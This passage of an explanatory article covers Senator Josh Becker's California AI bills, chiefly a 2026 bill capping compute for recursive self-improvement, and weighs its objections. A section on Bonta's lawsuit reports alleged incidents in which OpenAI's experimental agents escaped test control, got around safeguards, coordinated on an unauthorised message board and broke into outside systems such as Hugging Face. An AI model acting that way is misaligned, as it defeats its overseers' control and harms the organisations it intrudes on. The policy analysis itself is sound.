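In other ways, SB 1000 made the law stricter. It removed the million-user threshold, so small developers must now comply. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that it ended the exemption for film, television and streaming services. Embedded data must now show whether AI created a file or altered an existing one. It need not show which parts were altered, and minor edits such as cropping don't count. The data must also work with widely recognised industry standards. The original law already called for disclosures "consistent with widely accepted industry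 standards", so this change was smaller than Becker suggested when he said that the original had no such requirement.

Disability Rights California raised a problem the 2024 law had overlooked. Some people who can't speak because of illness use AI voices, and an AI label could make their own words look synthetic or reveal their disability. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, but only until 2029, because Becker did not want a permanent exemption that others could abuse. Companies that falsely claim to qualify face a $50,000 penalty. After the exemption ends, the embedded data must identify such systems.

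### Later AI bills

Becker had less success with two other AI bills. SB 468, introduced in February 2025, would have required businesses to run a full information security programme if they used high-risk AI to process personal data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *High-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2025) lists employment, housing, education and health care among the areas where companies use such systems. Becker told the committee that these "life-altering systems handle vast amounts of personal data", according to the Transparency Coalition's *Big Tuesday in Sacramento*. The committee approved the bill 11 to 0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, held it on 23 May 2025. The bill formally died on 2 February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB468*.

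Later that month he introduced SB 1142, the Digital Dignity Act, which dealt with realistic AI copies of real people. SB 942 could help a viewer recognise such a copy, but it gave the person depicted no way to have it taken down. Becker said in his office's *Senator Becker Introduces Digital Dignity Act to Protect Californians* that nobody should have their "voice, face, or identity stolen by an algorithm". The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that had also supported SB 942, sponsored the bill.

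SB 1142 would have required large platforms that both make and host AI content to let people withdraw access to their digital replicas. Platforms would also have had to ban unlawful replicas and respond to reports of them, and people who distributed harmful ones would have faced greater liability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Digital Dignity Act* (2026). Two committees approved the bill with no votes against it, but the Appropriations Committee held it on 14 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1142* (2026).

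Another senator, Angelique Ashby, did get a bill on digital replicas passed that year. Her SB 1111 became law on 30 September, the same day as Becker's SB 1000. It extends existing laws against impersonating people without their consent to digital replicas (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

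## What would his 2026 bill on self-improving AI do?

Becker's bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how far the leading AI companies can use AI to build more powerful AI. He introduced it on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, and it is still at the start of the legislative process.

### The existing law on frontier AI

California already regulates frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main law on them is SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they keep their models safe. They must also report serious safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency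 Services (CalOES). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the reporting deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, he convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows the report they published in June 2025. Legislators then narrowed the bill further to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly.

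Becker voted for SB 53 on 28 May 2025, when the Senate passed it 37 to 0 (California Legislature, 2025). His vote is weak evidence of his views on frontier AI, because nobody voted against the bill and the experts had not yet published their report.

### From the Frontier AI Safety Act to the December bill

The Frontier AI Safety Act, which Becker announced in autumn 2026, was modest at first. It dealt with compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run or study AI models. According to the California Senate Democrats, major developers would have to publish the percentage of their research and development compute that they use for safety, and CalOES could set minimum standards. If a company used 5 percent for safety, for example, the public would know, and the state might require 10 percent.

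Such a figure would make companies easier to compare, but it would measure effort rather than results. A company could devote a lot of compute to poor safety research, and some useful precautions, such as stricter rules on who can use an unreleased model, need hardly any compute.

Senator Josh Becker scheduled two online forums on AI for 26 and 27 October. The first, on AI risks, was to include the advocacy group Encode, and the second, on safety research, was to include the Secure AI Project. Both groups had sponsored SB 53 and later sponsored Becker's December bill along with Attorney General Bonta.

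By then other California politicians also wanted stricter rules. At an Assembly hearing on 27 October, legislators questioned AI executives about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, promised a "package of bills" for the new session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Three weeks later Newsom published his own recommendations, which included independent safety testing throughout a model's development and giving the state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

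Newsom also wanted a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors that can do the same. This is the main subject of Becker's December bill, though his autumn announcement did not mention it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on AI legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

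The December bill is probably the Frontier AI Safety Act with a new name and several additions. It keeps the published figures on safety compute, and CalOES could still require a minimum share. The limits on self-improvement are new. Becker's office presented the bill in a video titled *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. "First-of-its-kind" slightly overstates the bill's novelty, since Newsom had recommended a cap in November and a member of Congress had planned an outright ban in September.

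### What companies would have to do

The fullest account of the bill is The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It describes five main parts:

1. Developers publish a monthly report on their most advanced models, showing how much compute goes to safety and how much to making the models more capable.
2. Independent evaluators verify the reports.
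3. Developers can devote only a limited share of their compute to recursive self-improvement.
4. They must wait before using a new model internally to train others.
5. CalOES reviews the cap and the waiting period every quarter and can change both.

The first two parts go well beyond SB 53, which requires companies to publish their own safety plans but doesn't require an outside auditor to check them. Becker would bring back the independent checks that legislators removed in 2025 and make them monthly.

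The cap is a percentage of a lab's compute, so a lab can do more self-improvement work by buying more chips. If the cap were 20 percent, for example, a lab with 100 units of compute could use 20 for self-improvement. If its total grew to 250 units, it could use 50 and still comply, though it would be doing two and a half times as much of the work the bill is supposed to slow down. CalOES would have to cut the cap to 8 percent to hold the lab at 20 units, and even that would not be enough if researchers found a way to get more out of each unit.

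The cap's effect also depends on which compute the share is calculated from. Becker's autumn proposal counted only research and development compute. If the new cap applied to a company's total compute, the company could raise its allowance by adding servers for its customers, even without doing more research.

A waiting period works differently, because a company can't shorten it by buying chips. Suppose a lab takes four months to build a model and uses each one to build the next. A two-month wait between generations would cut its output from three generations a year to two. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, since the lab could keep working with its older models during the wait. But the wait would also give the lab and outside evaluators time to test a model before it helped build its successor. The waiting period may therefore matter more than the cap.

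It isn't clear when these limits would start. The newspaper's first report describes a cap and a wait that would apply to companies automatically. Its second, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes powers that CalOES could use only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. CalOES could then limit frontier research, restrict the automation of AI research, require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks and delay the internal use of new models. According to the article, lawmakers would make the finding, which would be unusual because legislatures normally leave such decisions to an agency.

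The two accounts may be compatible, if CalOES could impose the limits after a finding and then had to review them every quarter. But the difference matters, because an automatic cap would force companies to change their plans as soon as the law took effect, while under a conditional cap they might never have to do more than publish their figures.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he did not name them. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be among them. SB 53 sorts companies by revenue and compute, which are relatively easy to measure. Speed is harder to define, and the ranking could change within months. A sixth lab could also catch up while its competitors were under the cap. But a short list would spare startups and university researchers, who lack the compute to cause the problem and the staff to write monthly reports.

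### Why Becker and Bonta want it

Becker's main argument is that "we need to make sure humans control AI and not AI controlling humans," as he said at the Capitol. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the safety research firm Guidelight AI Standards, said that using AI to train new AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers. Critics of the practice worry that companies deploy new systems before anyone understands the risks. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project named large-scale cyberattacks as one possible result. Some in the industry agree about the danger, including Anthropic, which has warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to humans losing control of AI.

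Bonta's reasons come partly from his work as attorney general. In September 2026 he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). In November his office sued OpenAI over events that summer, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that experimental models got out of its control and broke into other organisations' systems. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI took too long to disclose what had happened.

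In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents got around safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois responded by calling on the leading companies to agree to slow down until safety research caught up, with independent checks that they were doing so.

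Bonta said the bill would help with the problems behind his lawsuit. It is less relevant than he suggests, since the allegations are about poorly secured tests and late disclosure. A cap on self-improvement would not by itself have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment. Newsom's proposals for verified containment and wider incident reporting address that failure more directly. But the incidents support the general case for slowing down, because they show that a leading company could not reliably control the models it already had. If AI helps to build new models faster, the company will have less time to fix such problems before the next model arrives.

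### Similar bills and proposals

Several politicians proposed limits on self-improving AI within a few months of each other, and two of the bills have almost the same name. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced separate legislation to pause the development of self-improving AI on the same day Becker introduced his bill. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would also strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure there are plans for shutting down unsafe AI.

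The federal proposal comes from Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards in place, and it includes criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026).

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Level | What it would do |
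|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Josh Becker | State | Cap the share of compute for self-improvement and delay the internal use of new models |
| Moratorium bill | Jerry McNerney | State | Pause self-improvement temporarily |
| Oversight bill | Jerry McNerney | State | Require continuous human oversight, with outside evaluators |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna | Federal | Ban self-improvement until federal safeguards exist |
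| Governor's recommendations | Gavin Newsom | State | Create a power to cap self-improvement |

Of the two approaches in the State Senate, Becker's bill would slow AI self-improvement with a cap, whereas McNerney's would pause it temporarily. A pause is easier to explain and leaves companies less room to argue about percentages. A cap restricts them less, so they may oppose it less strongly, and the state can adjust it as the evidence changes. Both approaches need a workable definition of self-improvement.

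### Objections

That definition is probably the bill's weakest point. An engineer might ask an AI model to speed up the software that will train its successor. The model would be helping to build a more capable system, but a person would have chosen the task and would check the answer. Newsom's recommendations describe recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". Under that wording, a company could have an employee approve each step and report no self-improvement. If the law instead counted any help from AI, the cap might cover most of what a leading lab does.

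Safety work is just as hard to separate from other work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, and companies would have good reason to count it as safety work. One frontier developer has proposed that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under Becker's bill, independent evaluators would have to check the companies' own figures.

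Sorting work into categories is a serious problem, and tax authorities face a similar one when they decide which of a company's costs count as research. They manage with written definitions, records and audits, although companies often dispute the results. Monthly reports would help because evaluators could see if a project suddenly moved between categories. It might be sensible to collect these figures for some months before setting a cap. A cap could also slow safety research, since AI can speed up that work too. Exempting safety research would avoid this, but it would give companies another reason to label their work as safety research.

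Another objection is that the work would move elsewhere. Companies can train models in data centres outside California, so the law would have to apply to the company wherever its chips are. Moving a company and its researchers is much harder than renting servers in another state. Bonta argues that California has a particular responsibility to act because the industry is there. This is a good argument about American companies, but it doesn't cover foreign ones. If a developer abroad were close behind, a cap might only change who built the most powerful system first. Wiener's proposed pact could in principle include companies that California can't regulate, but they would have to agree to join.

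Some members of Congress prefer a single national standard. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency and independent assessments from developers that invest heavily in AI research. In Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, contrasted its uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty state laws. The developer's plan that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would go further by copying parts of state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then stopping states from making their own.

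Becker opposed President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. In *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order* (2025), he called the attacks on states "reckless" and said the federal government should adopt California's rules. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass a law like Becker's. Peters is right that companies would find one set of rules simpler, but a national standard is only a reason to drop the state bill if it deals with the same risk, and transparency rules alone would not limit self-improvement. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead passed a law that overrode state rules, Becker's limits could be overridden too.

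Finally, Becker said he and his colleagues were still working out what independent evaluation would cost. Five companies filing every month would produce 60 reports a year for evaluators to verify. The companies could easily afford the evaluations, but CalOES would also need people who understand AI research well enough to reset the limits four times a year. SB 53 has given the agency some experience with incident reports, but deciding how fast an industry should move is a much bigger job. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which held two of Becker's earlier AI bills, will probably want an estimate before passing this one.
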